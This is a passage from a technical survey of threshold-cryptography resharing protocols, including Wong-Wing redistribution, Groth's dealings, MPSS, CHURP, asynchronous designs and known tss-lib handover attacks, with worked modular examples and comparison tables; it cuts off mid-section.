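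*Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) showed that this check is necessary but not sufficient. It proves that the pieces lie on a polynomial whose constant term matches the published commitment, but not that the constant term is the old holder's real share. In a refresh, everyone knows that the constant term must be 0, but in resharing it is a secret that only the old holder has.

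Suppose old holder 2 splits 10 instead of 7, using the polynomial 10 + 5z + z². It publishes 100, 93 and 64. New holder 3 receives 10 + 15 + 9 = 34, which is 0 modulo 17, and finds that 64^0 and 100·93^3·64^9 are both 1. The other four pieces also pass the check. The new shares are 6, 3, 10, 10 and 3, and any three of them give the key 2 instead of the original key.

The new committee could sign without noticing anything wrong, but its signatures would match the public key 79 instead of 93, so every verifier would reject them. If the old holders had already erased their shares, a single cheater would have destroyed the real key, even though the committee was meant to withstand one.

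Wong and colleagues found the same gap in a 1997 scheme by Frankel and others for sharing RSA keys. Its check uses information from the previous round, which works when the holders stay the same. New holders lack this information and have to accept whatever the old holders send them.

Their solution is a second check that compares the old holders' commitments with the joint public key. The new holders raise the commitment to each old share to the power of that holder's Lagrange weight and multiply the results. In the example, the weights 2 and −1 give 81²/34. Modulo 103, 81² is 72, and 34·93 is also 72, so the quotient is 93, the joint public key. If old holder 2 publishes 100 instead of 34, the quotient is 79, because 100·79 is also 72. This doesn't match 93, so the new holders reject the resharing.

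Wong and colleagues prove that if both checks pass, any large enough group of new holders can recover the original key. Every new holder announces whether its checks passed, and they compute their new shares only if all report success. Moving a key between two 34-of-100 committees would take 3,400 pieces and 1,156 commitments. Each new holder would compute about one exponentiation per commitment, which is little work for an operation done once a month or once a year.

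The second check works only if the new holders have the correct joint public key. In Wong and colleagues' protocol, the old holders supply it. Old holder 2 could announce 79 while old holder 1 announced 93, and the new holders would know that one of them was lying but not which. Wong and colleagues designed the protocol for archives, where the shared secret is a stored file and outsiders have nothing to compare it with. With a signing key, every verifier already has the joint public key, so the new holders can get it from a verifier or a published certificate without relying on the old committee.

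### Finding the cheater

A failed check does not identify the cheater, even if the new holders are sure of the joint public key. In the example, they see the commitments 81 and 100 and know that 81²/100 is not 93. Old holder 2 may have published 100 instead of 34, or old holder 1 may have published 81 instead of 66. The new holders cannot tell which, because 81²/34 and 66²/100 are both 93.

A vote among the dealing holders does not help, because up to t − 1 of the t may be cheating. Wong and colleagues therefore have the new holders start again with another group of t old holders, and continue until everything matches. If t − 1 of the n old holders cheat, the number of restarts can be as high as

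C(n, t) − C(n − t + 1, t)

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t holders out of n. The formula counts the groups that include at least one cheater:

| Old committee | Possible groups | Groups without a cheater | Restarts in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 1 | 125 |
| 10-of-19 | 92,378 | 1 | 92,377 |

Trying the groups in random order would on average take half as many restarts in these committees, which is a tolerable number for five holders but far too many for nineteen.

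A longer draft of the work, *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes*, describes an alternative in which the old holders keep the commitments to all their shares and pass these on, instead of only the commitment to the key. The draft uses the single commitment because it saves space and time. That makes sense for an archive, which would otherwise need a separate list of commitments for every file it stores. A signing committee needs only one list, and it already has one in the refresh protocol of Herzberg and colleagues.

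In the toy committee, this is the list of public values 81, 34 and 13. The new holders can ask all three old holders for this list and accept the majority version, as in a refresh. They then see that old holder 2 published 100 instead of 34, and can replace its pieces with old holder 3's without searching through groups. The majority must come from the whole old committee, including the holders who are not dealing.

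Wong and colleagues also assume that all the new holders are honest. The pieces travel over private channels, so if a new holder announces that its piece is wrong, the others cannot tell whether this is true. A single dishonest new holder can therefore stop every resharing attempt by falsely claiming that its piece is wrong.

### Dealings that anyone can check

In 2021 Jens Groth published a resharing protocol that removes the need for such complaints. Each old holder publishes one message, called a dealing. It contains commitments to the holder's polynomial, an encrypted piece for each new holder, and a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted pieces match the commitments. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so anyone can check all the pieces without decrypting them.

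The checkers also compare the dealing with the public record of the old shares. A dealing from old holder 2 that began with 100 instead of 34 would fail this check, and everyone would know who had sent it. Once t valid dealings are available, the new holders decrypt their pieces and combine them as in Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol.

Anyone can combine the commitments in the same way to get the public values of the new shares. For the new toy committee, these are 8, 81, 76, 76 and 81. These values are kept for the next resharing, so that each new committee can check that the previous holders reshared the correct shares without trusting them.

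Groth's encryption puts each piece, a secret number, in an exponent. Feldman's commitments do the same, so it is practical to prove that the encrypted piece matches the commitments. But to decrypt the piece, the new holder has to recover the number from the exponent, which is infeasible for a full-size number. The dealer therefore cuts each piece into small chunks, and the new holder recovers each chunk by searching through its possible values.

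A cheating dealer could encrypt a chunk that is too large for the new holder to find by searching, so the dealing must include a proof that the chunks are small. Groth's proof establishes this only approximately, so a dishonest dealer can still make the new holder search a wider range than an honest one would. As alinush notes in *Groth21 PVSS*, this slows decryption.

Because the dealings are public, an attacker can also store them. If the attacker copied a holder's decryption key years later, they could open every piece ever sent to that holder. Groth's encryption is forward secure, which means the holder regularly updates its decryption key in a way that nobody can reverse. The updated key cannot open earlier dealings, while the public key for encrypting to that holder stays the same. The holder still has to erase its earlier decryption keys.

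### Resharing on the Internet Computer

Groth designed the protocol for the Internet Computer, a network of blockchains developed by the DFINITY Foundation. Each blockchain, called a subnet, runs on a group of machines called nodes, which jointly sign the subnet's output. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *What mechanism ensures that a Subnet's public key is fixed?*, every subnet has one public key that does not change. When nodes join or leave, the subnet reshares the signing key.

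Programs on the network can also use shared keys to sign Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions, according to the Internet Computer's overview of *Chain-key cryptography*. On those blockchains, an account belongs to whoever can sign for its public key. If the public key changed whenever an operator replaced a machine, the programs would have to move their money to new accounts.

DFINITY needed a protocol that tolerates slow networks and broken machines. According to the Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures*, most published protocols for generating shared keys do not. Some fail or become insecure if messages arrive unexpectedly late, and others leave the committee unable to sign if a single node crashes.

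Accusations work poorly on a slow network because they need deadlines. An honest dealer whose defence arrives late will be treated as a cheater, and by the time a late accusation arrives, a false piece may already be part of someone's share. A dealing that carries its own proof needs no such deadline because nodes can check it whenever it arrives. The nodes also need to agree on which dealings to combine, and they can do so because the blockchain gives them all the same dealings in the same order.

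The Internet Computer's current documentation, *Chain-key cryptography*, describes one protocol that both creates and reshares keys and works with up to a third of the nodes faulty, or four in a subnet of 13. According to the page, resharing makes the shares of removed nodes useless. This holds for a single removed node, because its old share does not combine with the new ones, but an old quorum that kept its shares could still rebuild the key.

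Resharing a key can also involve more than an automatic change of nodes. In June 2025, andrea listed two follow-up proposals in the forum thread *Subnet Management* for resharing the production key of vetKeys, a service that derives encryption keys for programs on the network. One would register the data from which the subnet would recover, and the other would restart the halted subnet.

*Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design from Chainlink, a company whose networks supply blockchains with outside data. The design separates the dealers, who contribute the old shares, from the recipients, who get the new ones. The dealers agree on a package of dealings, which anyone can verify. The recipients do not have to send messages or be online, so a backup device that is never connected to a network can receive the package later and decrypt its share.

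The old and new thresholds can differ, and a recipient's share lies on a truly random polynomial even if some dealers try to influence the result. Breidenbach and colleagues aimed for a protocol that is simple to implement and audit, even though this made it slower. They designed it for committees of 16 to 64 members that run it at most once every 15 minutes. Most long-lived signing keys would need it far less often.

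The protocol can also copy a key to a second network as a backup. In that case the first committee keeps its shares, and both committees can sign under the same public key. This protects against losing the key, but a thief can then attack either committee.

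## An attacker present in both committees during the handover

During a handover, the old and new committees both hold material that could rebuild the key. The corruption bound allows the attacker up to c holders in each committee, for a total of up to 2c, which is at least t whenever c is 1 or more. The key stays safe only if the attacker cannot combine what it sees in one committee with what it sees in the other.

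If a committee hands over its key by refreshing the shares, an attacker can combine an old holder's share with a new holder's. Suppose the toy committee, whose shares 6, 7 and 8 lie on the line 5 + x, moves the key to three new holders by adding shares of zero. It adds 3x, and each old holder passes its updated share to the new holder with the same number. The new shares are 9, 13 and 0. An attacker who controls old holder 2 sees 13 before that holder sends it, and one who also controls new holder 3 sees 0. The weights for holders 2 and 3 are 3 and −2, so the attacker computes 3·13 − 2·0 = 39, or 5 modulo 17, and has the key after corrupting only one holder in each committee. *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) describes this leak and notes that letting the new holders do the addition does not help, because they would then see the old shares.

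Resharing by splitting each share does not have this problem. In the earlier move to a 3-of-5 committee, an attacker might control old holder 1 and new holders 1 and 2. The attacker then knows old holder 1's polynomial and two pieces from old holder 2, 13 and 4. For each of the 17 possible values of old holder 2's share, exactly one parabola fits that value and both pieces, so the attacker learns neither the share nor the key. In general, corrupt new holders are one piece short of determining any honest dealer's polynomial, and at least one of the t dealers is honest.

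But the versions of that method published by 2007 had other weaknesses. The protocol of Wong and colleagues required all new holders to be honest, and a few cheaters in the old committee could force an exponential number of restarts. Later designers looked for acceptably efficient protocols that withstand c cheaters in each committee.

### Masking every new share

MPSS, the protocol Schultz developed with help from Barbara Liskov and Moses Liskov, still adds shares of zero but hides the result from the old holders. The old committee generates a polynomial Q that is 0 at 0, as in a refresh. For each new holder, it also generates a random mask that is 0 at that holder's number, as in the repair of a lost share. Each old holder learns only the sum of Q and the mask at its own number. It adds this sum to its old share and sends the result to that new holder.

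Suppose the new holders have the numbers 4, 5 and 6, Q is again 3x, and the mask for new holder 4 is 2(x − 4). Old holder 1 sees only the sum of Q and the mask, 3 − 6 = −3, adds it to its share of 6, and sends 3. Old holder 2 sees 6 − 4 = 2, adds it to its share of 7, and sends 9. New holder 4 extends the line through 3 and 9 to its own number and gets 21, or 4 modulo 17. This is the right share, because the new line is 5 + 4x and the mask is 0 at 4. If new holder 4 extends the line to 0 instead, it gets 14, which is not the key.

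Old and new holders must have different numbers. If a new holder had the number 1, its mask would be 0 at 1, so old holder 1 would see the unmasked value of Q there and could work out the new holder's share. Schultz suggests deriving each machine's number from a hash of its public key.

MPSS requires a lot of communication because of the masks. Every old holder contributes to a separate mask for every new holder, and each mask needs a value for every other old holder. If each committee has n members, one holder's message therefore contains on the order of n² values. With n senders and n recipients, the total traffic grows as n⁴.

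### Switching to a higher threshold during the handover

Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CHURP*, avoided the masks by raising the threshold for the duration of the handover. They share the key through a polynomial in two variables, B(x, y), whose value at (0, 0) is the key. Its degree is c in x and 2c in y. For the toy committee, c is 1, and one such polynomial is

B(x, y) = 5 + x + 2y + 3y² + xy²

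Between handovers, holder i has the polynomial B(i, y), which Maram and colleagues call a full share. Holder 1 has 6 + 2y + 4y², holder 2 has 7 + 2y + 5y² and holder 3 has 8 + 2y + 6y². The constant terms are still 6, 7 and 8, so any two holders can sign as before.

A reduced share fixes y instead of x. For y = 1, 2 and 3, the reduced shares are 10 + 2x, 4 + 5x and 4 + 10x. Their constant terms 10, 4 and 4 lie on the parabola 5 + 2y + 3y², so recovering the key takes three reduced shares, or 2c + 1 in general.

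The old holders begin the handover by giving reduced shares to 2c + 1 members of the new committee. Old holder i sends new holder j the value B(i, j). New holder 3 receives 14 from old holder 1 and 7 from old holder 2. Its reduced share is the line through the points (1, 14) and (2, 7), which is 4 + 10x.

An attacker with c full shares and up to 2c reduced shares still cannot find the key. Consider the product of a factor (x − i) for each stolen full share and a factor (y − j) for each stolen reduced share. It has degree c in x and at most 2c in y, so it is a polynomial of the permitted kind. It is 0 at every point the stolen shares reveal, but not at (0, 0). Adding any nonzero constant multiple of it to B therefore changes the key without changing anything the attacker has seen, so every candidate key remains possible.

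The new holders randomise the polynomial while they hold reduced shares. They first run the ordinary zero-sharing step with polynomials of degree 2c, which gives each holder one value. For example, if the dealt polynomials sum to 2y + y², the values are 3, 8 and 15. Each new holder then picks a random polynomial of degree c in x with its own value as the constant term, and adds it to its reduced share. The key does not change, because the constant terms are shares of 0.

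To switch back, each new holder evaluates its new reduced share at every other holder's number and sends out the results. Modulo 17, the handover runs as follows:

| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced share received | 10 + 2x | 4 + 5x | 4 + 10x |
| Polynomial added | 3 + 4x | 8 + 2x | 15 + 6x |
| New reduced share | 13 + 6x | 12 + 7x | 2 + 16x |
| Value for new holder 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
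| Value for new holder 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Value for new holder 3 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

New holder 1 now has three points, 2, 2 and 1, on its full share. It weights them by 3, −3 and 1 to find the constant term, 3·2 − 3·2 + 1 = 1. The other two new holders get 14 and 10 in the same way. These three values lie on 5 + 13x, so the new committee is again 2-of-3, with the same key and new shares. The old holders then erase their full shares, and the new holders erase their reduced shares. The old committee can keep signing until the new one is ready.

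In earlier protocols based on two-variable polynomials, every holder dealt a complete polynomial, sending on the order of n² values per holder and n³ in total. In CHURP, each holder deals two one-variable polynomials, which reduces the total to the order of n². Maram and colleagues point out that the same technique would also cut the traffic of the 1995 refresh protocol by a factor of n.

CHURP needs more than 2c old holders to take part in the handover, so that t honest ones remain even if c of the participants cheat. In a 20-member committee, c can be at most 9 if everyone takes part, but only 7 if a quarter of the members have left by then.

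Changing the threshold takes extra steps. The new committee can raise it by randomising with a polynomial of higher degree. To lower it, the old committee adds virtual holders, who take part in the handover and whose shares are public. If c falls by 2, the committee needs four virtual holders. Splitting the shares handles either change without these extra steps.

### Constant-size commitments and their set-up

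Feldman's method needs a commitment for every coefficient, and sending all of them to every holder would undo CHURP's reduction in communication. Maram and colleagues instead use KZG, a scheme by Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg that commits to a whole polynomial with one value, whose size doesn't depend on the degree.

KZG depends on a secret number α that nobody may know. During set-up, a trusted party or a group picks α, publishes g raised to α, α², α³ and so on, and destroys α. Anyone can combine these powers to compute g raised to f(α), which is the commitment to f. To prove that f(2) is 8, the dealer divides f(x) − 8 by x − 2, which leaves no remainder only if the claim is true. The dealer then publishes g raised to the quotient's value at α as the proof.

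New holder 1's reduced share is f(x) = 13 + 6x. If α is 4, then f(4) is 3 modulo 17. Dividing f(x) − 8 by x − 2 gives exactly 6. The checkers confirm that 3 − 8 equals 6·(4 − 2), since both are 12 modulo 17. They see these numbers only as exponents, but certain elliptic curves have an operation called a pairing that lets them check one such multiplication.

Anyone who kept α could cheat. To claim that f(2) is 9, a cheater needs a number that gives 3 − 9, which is 11 modulo 17, when multiplied by 4 − 2. The number 14 works, because 2 × 14 = 28, which is also 11 modulo 17. A cheater who doesn't know α cannot compute this number. A group can run the set-up together, which is safe if at least one member destroys its contribution. KZG also relies on a mathematical assumption that is less well studied than the hardness of discrete logarithms.

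Maram and colleagues therefore added a check that does not use KZG. Much as in the protocol of Wong and colleagues, each new holder publishes g raised to its signing share, and these values must combine to give the joint public key. The holders also test a random combination of the reduced shares to confirm that its degree is at most c. They must draw the random factors after everyone has fixed their shares, or a cheater could choose errors that cancel out.

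If this check fails, the holders run further tests to find out whether someone cheated or KZG itself has failed. If KZG has failed, they switch to a version that needs no trusted set-up but is secure only if fewer than a third of the holders are corrupt, instead of fewer than half. A committee of 20 could then tolerate six corrupt holders instead of nine.

CHURP has a similar fallback for ordinary cheating. In the fast version, holders exchange most data privately and each post only a hash on a public ledger, such as a blockchain. If they detect a false message, they can't prove who sent it, so they start again and post every message on the ledger, where everyone can identify and expel a cheater. The ledger then stores on the order of n² values instead of n, and because all n holders read them, total traffic grows to the order of n³. A late message also triggers the slower version but does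 not endanger the key.

### What CHURP costs

Maram and colleagues ran the fast version on up to about 1,000 rented machines with two virtual processors each. A handover among about 100 holders took 2.9 seconds with all machines in one region and 4.5 seconds with machines spread over North America, Asia and Europe. With 1,001 holders, it took about three minutes. These times exclude the ledger, which was simulated by a single trusted machine; a write to Ethereum took about 15 seconds at the time. The committee also kept the same members throughout, and all of them followed the protocol.

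With 101 holders and c = 50, the holders sent each other about 2.3 megabytes in total and wrote 32 bytes each to the ledger. Maram and colleagues also implemented the fast version of MPSS, which needed about 5.3 gigabytes for 100 holders, 2,300 times as much. They report a saving of at least a thousandfold from 65 holders upwards. Their formulas, 226n² + 325n bytes for CHURP and 53.667n⁴ for MPSS, give much smaller savings for small committees:

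| Holders | CHURP | MPSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 kB | 34 kB | 5 |
| 10 | 26 kB | 537 kB | 21 |
| 20 | 97 kB | 8.6 MB | 89 |
| 100 | 2.3 MB | 5.4 GB | 2,300 |

Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues (2015), in *Communication-Optimal Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups*, had already reduced the traffic per secret to a constant, but only for large batches. Their protocol packs many secrets into one polynomial and relies on no cryptographic assumptions. To tolerate corruption of nearly half the holders, it replaces each holder with a group that acts as a single holder. Maram and colleagues calculate that tolerating even just under a third would require groups of 576 members, which rules out the protocol for one key shared among a few institutions.

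### Oasis's version

*ADR 0023* (2025), a design document with the status "Proposed", describes the Oasis blockchain's own version of CHURP. Oasis machines called key managers supply the encryption keys for programs that keep their data private. Each key manager runs in an enclave, a part of the processor that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. At present, all key managers have copies of the same master secrets, so an attacker who breaks one enclave gets all the secrets. With CHURP, each enclave would have only a share.

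The design keeps the switch to a higher threshold but drops both of the techniques that reduce communication in CHURP. Each dealer commits separately to every coefficient of its two-variable polynomial on a standard elliptic curve, P-384, instead of using KZG, so no one has to trust a set-up. Every candidate for the new committee also deals a complete two-variable polynomial, as in the older protocols. With c = 9, each dealer sends 190 commitments to each other candidate. In a committee of 20, the commitments alone take up about 3.5 megabytes per handover, compared with 97 kilobytes for everything in Maram and colleagues' version. For a committee of this size, avoiding the trusted set-up probably justifies the extra data.

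Candidates apply one epoch ahead by posting a hash of their commitments on the blockchain. After the exchange, each posts a hash of the combined commitments to confirm that it has its share. The new committee takes over only when all candidates have posted the same hash, and the old holders then delete their shares. If a candidate is late or posts a different hash, the blockchain discards the attempt and everyone has to apply again. If the membership has not changed, the holders skip both switches and only randomise their shares.

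### Epochs without a common clock

An attacker can make an honest holder miss a protocol's deadlines, and so look faulty, by flooding its network connection rather than breaking in. Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse give this in *APSS* as a reason for designing asynchronous protocols, which make no assumption about how long a message takes.

This requires a larger committee. Since c holders may never answer, the others can wait for only n − c replies. Up to c of those replies may come from corrupt holders, because the c missing replies may belong to honest holders who are slow. That leaves n − 2c honest replies, which must number at least t = c + 1, so n must be at least 3c + 1. A committee that can withstand two corrupt holders needs seven members instead of five.

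An epoch also needs a new definition, because the holders no longer move to new shares at the same moment. Schultz considers two definitions. A global epoch lasts until the last honest holder has erased its old shares, so an attacker who cuts off one holder can prolong the epoch and use the time to break into others. A local epoch ends for each holder when that holder erases its own shares and keys. Schultz chose the local definition, which gives the attacker more freedom and so makes the security claim stronger.

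That freedom allows what Schultz calls an isolation attack. Suppose an attacker controls holder 1 of a 2-of-4 committee and cuts off holder 4. The other three complete a handover, and holders 2 and 3 erase their shares. The attacker then breaks into holder 2, which has no share left to steal. Next, the attacker reconnects holder 4 and makes holders 1 and 2 act as if the old epoch is still running. Three holders are enough for a handover, so holder 4 joins and sends its share, masked with numbers the attacker supplied. The attacker removes the mask and has two shares of the same key.

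To stop this, holders sign their protocol messages with forward-secure keys, which they update like the decryption keys in Groth's protocol. An attacker who breaks into holder 2 after it has left an epoch cannot sign messages for that epoch, so holder 4 would reject holder 2's messages.

In practice, someone still has to decide when to begin a handover. Schultz gives the example of an operator who is confident that no more than c holders will fail in 24 hours. That operator might start a handover every 12 hours, which leaves 12 hours for delays.

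### Late messages and faulty dealers

Zhou and colleagues' protocol, APSS, does not depend on timing, but its overhead grows exponentially. As Schultz describes it, APSS replaces Shamir's polynomials with a separate split of the key for every possible group of t holders, and all t parts of a split are necessary. A 2-of-4 committee has six such groups, and a 4-of-10 committee has 210. To avoid waiting for a coordinator who may be corrupt, the holders run the protocol t times in parallel, each with a different coordinator. According to Schultz, an implementation by Chen sent 47 kilobytes for c = 1, 3.4 megabytes for c = 2 and 220 megabytes for c = 3.

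Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues published a protocol with polynomial complexity in 2002. Each holder splits its share using a polynomial in two variables. A holder who never receives its piece can reconstruct it from values that the others hold, because their polynomials share points with its own. The holders then run a randomised agreement protocol to settle which dealings to combine, so they don't have to wait for a deadline or a coordinator. Traffic still grows as n⁴, and the protocol can only refresh shares within one committee.

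MPSS lies between the two approaches. Late messages cannot expose the key, but the protocol is certain to finish only if delays do not keep growing exponentially. A coordinator proposes which dealings to use, and the holders replace it if it takes too long. With honest coordinators, the protocol takes a fixed number of rounds. In the worst case, the first c coordinators are corrupt and the holders must replace each in turn.

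*Long Live The Honey Badger*, by Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, reduced the traffic for a handover to n³, whether or not anyone cheats. As in Groth's protocol, each old holder broadcasts encrypted pieces of its share with a proof, and the new holders ignore any dealing that does not match the public commitments from the previous handover.

The broadcast method guarantees that if one honest new holder receives a dealing, all the others eventually will too. The new holders must still agree on the same t dealings. A corrupt holder might propose dealings that will never arrive, so an honest holder supports a proposal only once it has received every dealing in it. Any winning proposal therefore consists of dealings that at least one honest holder already has and the rest will receive. A slow holder only has to wait for its messages, and nobody has to run a recovery procedure.

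The protocol also lets a committee set its threshold above the minimum needed to tolerate cheaters. With ten holders, up to three may cheat, and the threshold can be anything from 4 to 7. If it is 7, an attacker who only reads data would need seven shares to steal the key, but signing also requires seven holders to be available. This setting suits a key for which theft is worse than delay.

This option is slow when the committee moves many keys. On one core of a laptop, a holder took about 7,700 seconds to receive and pass on 1,000 keys with ten holders and 14,600 seconds with 19, or roughly 8 and 15 seconds per key. The holder spent most of that time encrypting the pieces and proving them correct. A version limited to the usual threshold took 24 seconds for all 1,000 keys with ten holders and 38 seconds with 19, but it drops the public commitments to each share, which signing committees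 use to identify a holder who sends a bad contribution. Both versions ran slightly faster when c holders crashed, because they had fewer dealings to process.

### Refresh without broadcast or agreement

Refresh protocols that tolerate nearly half the holders being corrupt have generally relied on a broadcast channel, which requires either deadlines or a trusted ledger. Asynchronous protocols replace the broadcast channel with agreement among the holders, which is impossible once a third of them are corrupt.

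One newer design avoids both. Only the old committee needs a common view of its committed or encrypted shares. The new holders can produce threshold signatures without agreeing on a single set of new shares. Up to c corrupt holders learn nothing about the key, and the handover completes as long as t holders are honest, so a 3-of-5 committee can withstand two corrupt holders without any deadline. A refresh takes twice as long as delivering one message.

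### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

Recent protocols mainly help large committees and services with many keys. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, cut traffic to n² when all holders are honest and messages arrive on time, and to n³ otherwise. Their main version, which needs a trusted set-up, took 1.9 to 8 seconds for committees of 4 to 64 on rented machines. They estimate that it sends 19 to 100 times less data than the protocol of Yurek and colleagues in the best case, and 8 to 14 times less in the worst.

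In *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications*, Feng, Gao and colleagues have the new committee check only a random sample of about 30 dealings, which very likely includes an honest one. Traffic then grows with n² even if some holders cheat. Their main protocol gives the new committee a new key, but they also describe an extension that keeps the old one. The main protocol took about a minute with 256 machines around the world. A committee of 20 would gain nothing from sampling because it has fewer than 30 dealings.

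Two other protocols replace most of the slow arithmetic with hash functions and symmetric encryption. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GoSSamer*, moved 1,994 keys per second between committees of ten, compared with 85 for the protocol of Yurek and colleagues. Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally and Communication Efficient Batched Asynchronous DPSS from Lightweight Cryptography*, moved 100,000 secrets between committees of 112 in under a minute. Both protocols protect the handover against quantum computers, but a quantum attacker could still compute a Schnorr signing key directly from the public key.

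Growth rates alone are a poor guide to a protocol's speed. In *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026) implemented, in a common framework, seven protocols of the kind that asynchronous resharing uses to deal shares. The number of messages was a poor predictor of delay, and the overhead of recovering from a fault could exceed what a fast path saved.

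### Choosing a protocol for five to twenty institutions

The table compares the main protocols, largely following the survey by Yurek and colleagues. Traffic is the total for one key, counting a broadcast once for every recipient, so the 1995 refresh protocol is cubic in the table. Some papers call it quadratic because they count only the n² private values.

| Protocol | Main assumptions | Corrupt holders tolerated | Traffic without faults | Traffic with faults |
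|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues (refresh only) | Deadlines, broadcast channel | Under 1/2 | n³ | n³ |
| Baron and colleagues | Deadlines, large batches | Just under 1/2 | Constant per secret | Constant per secret |
| CHURP | Deadlines, public ledger, trusted set-up | Under 1/2, or under 1/3 if the set-up fails | n² | n³ |
| MPSS | Reasonable delays, but only to finish | Under 1/3 | n⁴ | n⁴ |
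| APSS | No deadlines | Under 1/3 | Exponential | Exponential |
| Cachin and colleagues (refresh only) | No deadlines, trusted set-up | Under 1/3 | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| Yurek and colleagues (single key) | No deadlines | Under 1/3 | n³ | n³ |
| Hu and colleagues | No deadlines, trusted set-up | Under 1/3 | n² | n³ |
| Feng and colleagues | No deadlines, shared random choices | Under 1/3 | About 30n² | About 30n² |

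Traffic hardly matters for five to twenty institutions that refresh weekly and change members every few years. Even MPSS would send less than 9 megabytes among 20 holders. In PIVOT, Sharma and Srivastava likewise accept that resharing takes more resources than a single use of the key, because they expect resharing only when the committee or the threshold changes.

The number of corrupt holders the committee can withstand matters much more. With deadlines, a committee of five can tolerate two corrupt holders and a committee of 20 can tolerate nine. The asynchronous protocols in the table tolerate one and six. Recruiting more institutions to make up the difference would cost far more than the traffic, since each one needs secure premises, trained staff and regular audits.

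Such a committee can also set long deadlines. A blockchain that changes members automatically may have to decide within seconds whether a machine has failed, but institutions can allow a day and telephone anyone who has not answered. An attacker would then have to block an institution's messages for the whole day without anyone noticing. Under these conditions, splitting the shares protects the key against c corrupt holders in each committee, as long as every dealing comes with public commitments and a proof. This method avoids KZG's trusted set-up, allows any change of threshold, and gives auditors less code to check than CHURP, which has three versions and tests that switch between them.

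## Handovers that are interrupted or sabotaged

A handover has to end the same way for every honest holder. If some holders switch to their new shares and erase the old ones while others keep the old ones, both groups may have too few shares to sign.

Suppose a 3-of-4 committee refreshes its shares, and a power cut stops two holders from saving their new ones. The committee then has two old shares and two new ones, but it needs three from the same epoch. Combining all four does not help, because they are one share short of determining both the old and new polynomials. The committee cannot use its key because of the same property that stops a thief from combining shares from different epochs.

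A committee can survive a split during a refresh if n is at least 3c + 1. At least 2c + 1 holders are then honest, and however they divide into two groups, one group has at least t = c + 1 of them. That group can keep signing and restore the others' shares. A 3-of-7 committee is large enough, but a 3-of-5 committee is not, because one corrupt holder can refuse to help while the other four split two and two. Size alone doesn't guarantee survival when the key moves to new holders, since the old holders may erase their shares before enough new ones have saved theirs.

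### Forget and forgive

*Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2020) showed how a single cheater could cause a split in tss-lib, a library that large organisations used in their cryptocurrency wallets. The library divides keys into shares for ECDSA, Bitcoin's original signature scheme.

During a resharing, each new holder checked the pieces it received and, if all of them were valid, overwrote its old share with the new one. Otherwise, it stopped and kept its old share, while the others carried on. A cheater could therefore leave some holders with new shares and others with old ones by sending valid pieces to some and invalid pieces to the rest. Aumasson and Shlomovits called this attack "forget-and-forgive".

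A single cheating member could sabotage the handover, even in a committee meant to withstand several. In some cases an outsider could do the same by corrupting selected messages on the network. The owners would be locked out of their money, and would lose it for good if they had no separate backup of the key. An attacker who took part in enough resharings could also demand a ransom.

The library lacked a way for holders to report a bad piece to everyone. In the 1995 refresh protocol, by contrast, holders broadcast their accusations and settle them before anyone updates a share. The repair, in BNB Chain's *bnb-chain/tss-lib v1.1.0*, added a final round in which every new holder sends a confirmation to both committees. Nobody saves anything to disk until all the confirmations have arrived. A cheater can still make the resharing fail, but it should then fail for everyone.

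A later change nearly undid this repair. In 2023 the company Thesis drafted a patch for an unrelated flaw in its own version of the library. The draft checked an additional proof during the confirmation round, so a holder could fail in the round meant to confirm that nobody had failed. Hess (2023) pointed this out in *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation*, a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, and Thesis added another confirmation round.

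### A confirmation for half the committee

The final round works only if everyone receives the same confirmations. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) describes what can happen when they don't. The Dutch bank ING had implemented the repair correctly, but the repair relies on a broadcast channel to deliver the same messages to everyone, and many real networks do not have one.

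In Kudelski's example, a 3-of-4 committee of A, B, C and D admits a fifth member, E, and keeps the threshold at 3. E follows the protocol until the last round, then confirms success to A and B and reports failure to C and D. A and B erase their old shares, while C and D discard their new ones. With the key 5, the old polynomial 5 + 16z + 5z² and the new polynomial 5 + 2z + 3z², the result modulo 17 is:

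| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 9 | 6 | 13 | 13 | none |
| New share | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Share kept | 10 (new) | 4 (new) | 13 (old) | 13 (old) | 5 (new) |

A and B can sign only with E's help. Multiplying the shares of A, B and E by their weights of 11, 4 and 3 gives 110 + 16 + 15 = 141, or 5 modulo 17. C and D cannot sign even with E's help, because E never had an old share. E can therefore demand money for every signature. Kudelski Security warns that without a broadcast channel, the repair might make matters worse.

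A trusted relay that forwards every message to everyone would prevent this. Without one, the holders can compare hashes of the messages they received, which would expose E's two versions. But E could lie in the comparison, or the network could fail, so that A's comparison succeeds and C's does not. Adding another round of confirmations only moves the problem to the new last round. Hess notes that preventing such disagreement in general requires Byzantine consensus, a procedure that brings all honest members to the same decision even if others lie.

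Many libraries leave agreement between the parties to their users. In *The Key to FROST*, Nick, Bickers and Ruffing found that several FROST implementations did so for key generation, and that engineers often don't know what kind of agreement they need. As of 2026, AnvoIO's *tss-lib*, a maintained successor to the library that Aumasson and Shlomovits attacked, still relies on developers to supply their own reliable broadcast.

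### Too many coefficients

A cheater can also ruin every share at once while passing all of Feldman's checks. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how one participant in key generation can secretly raise the threshold, even above the number of holders.

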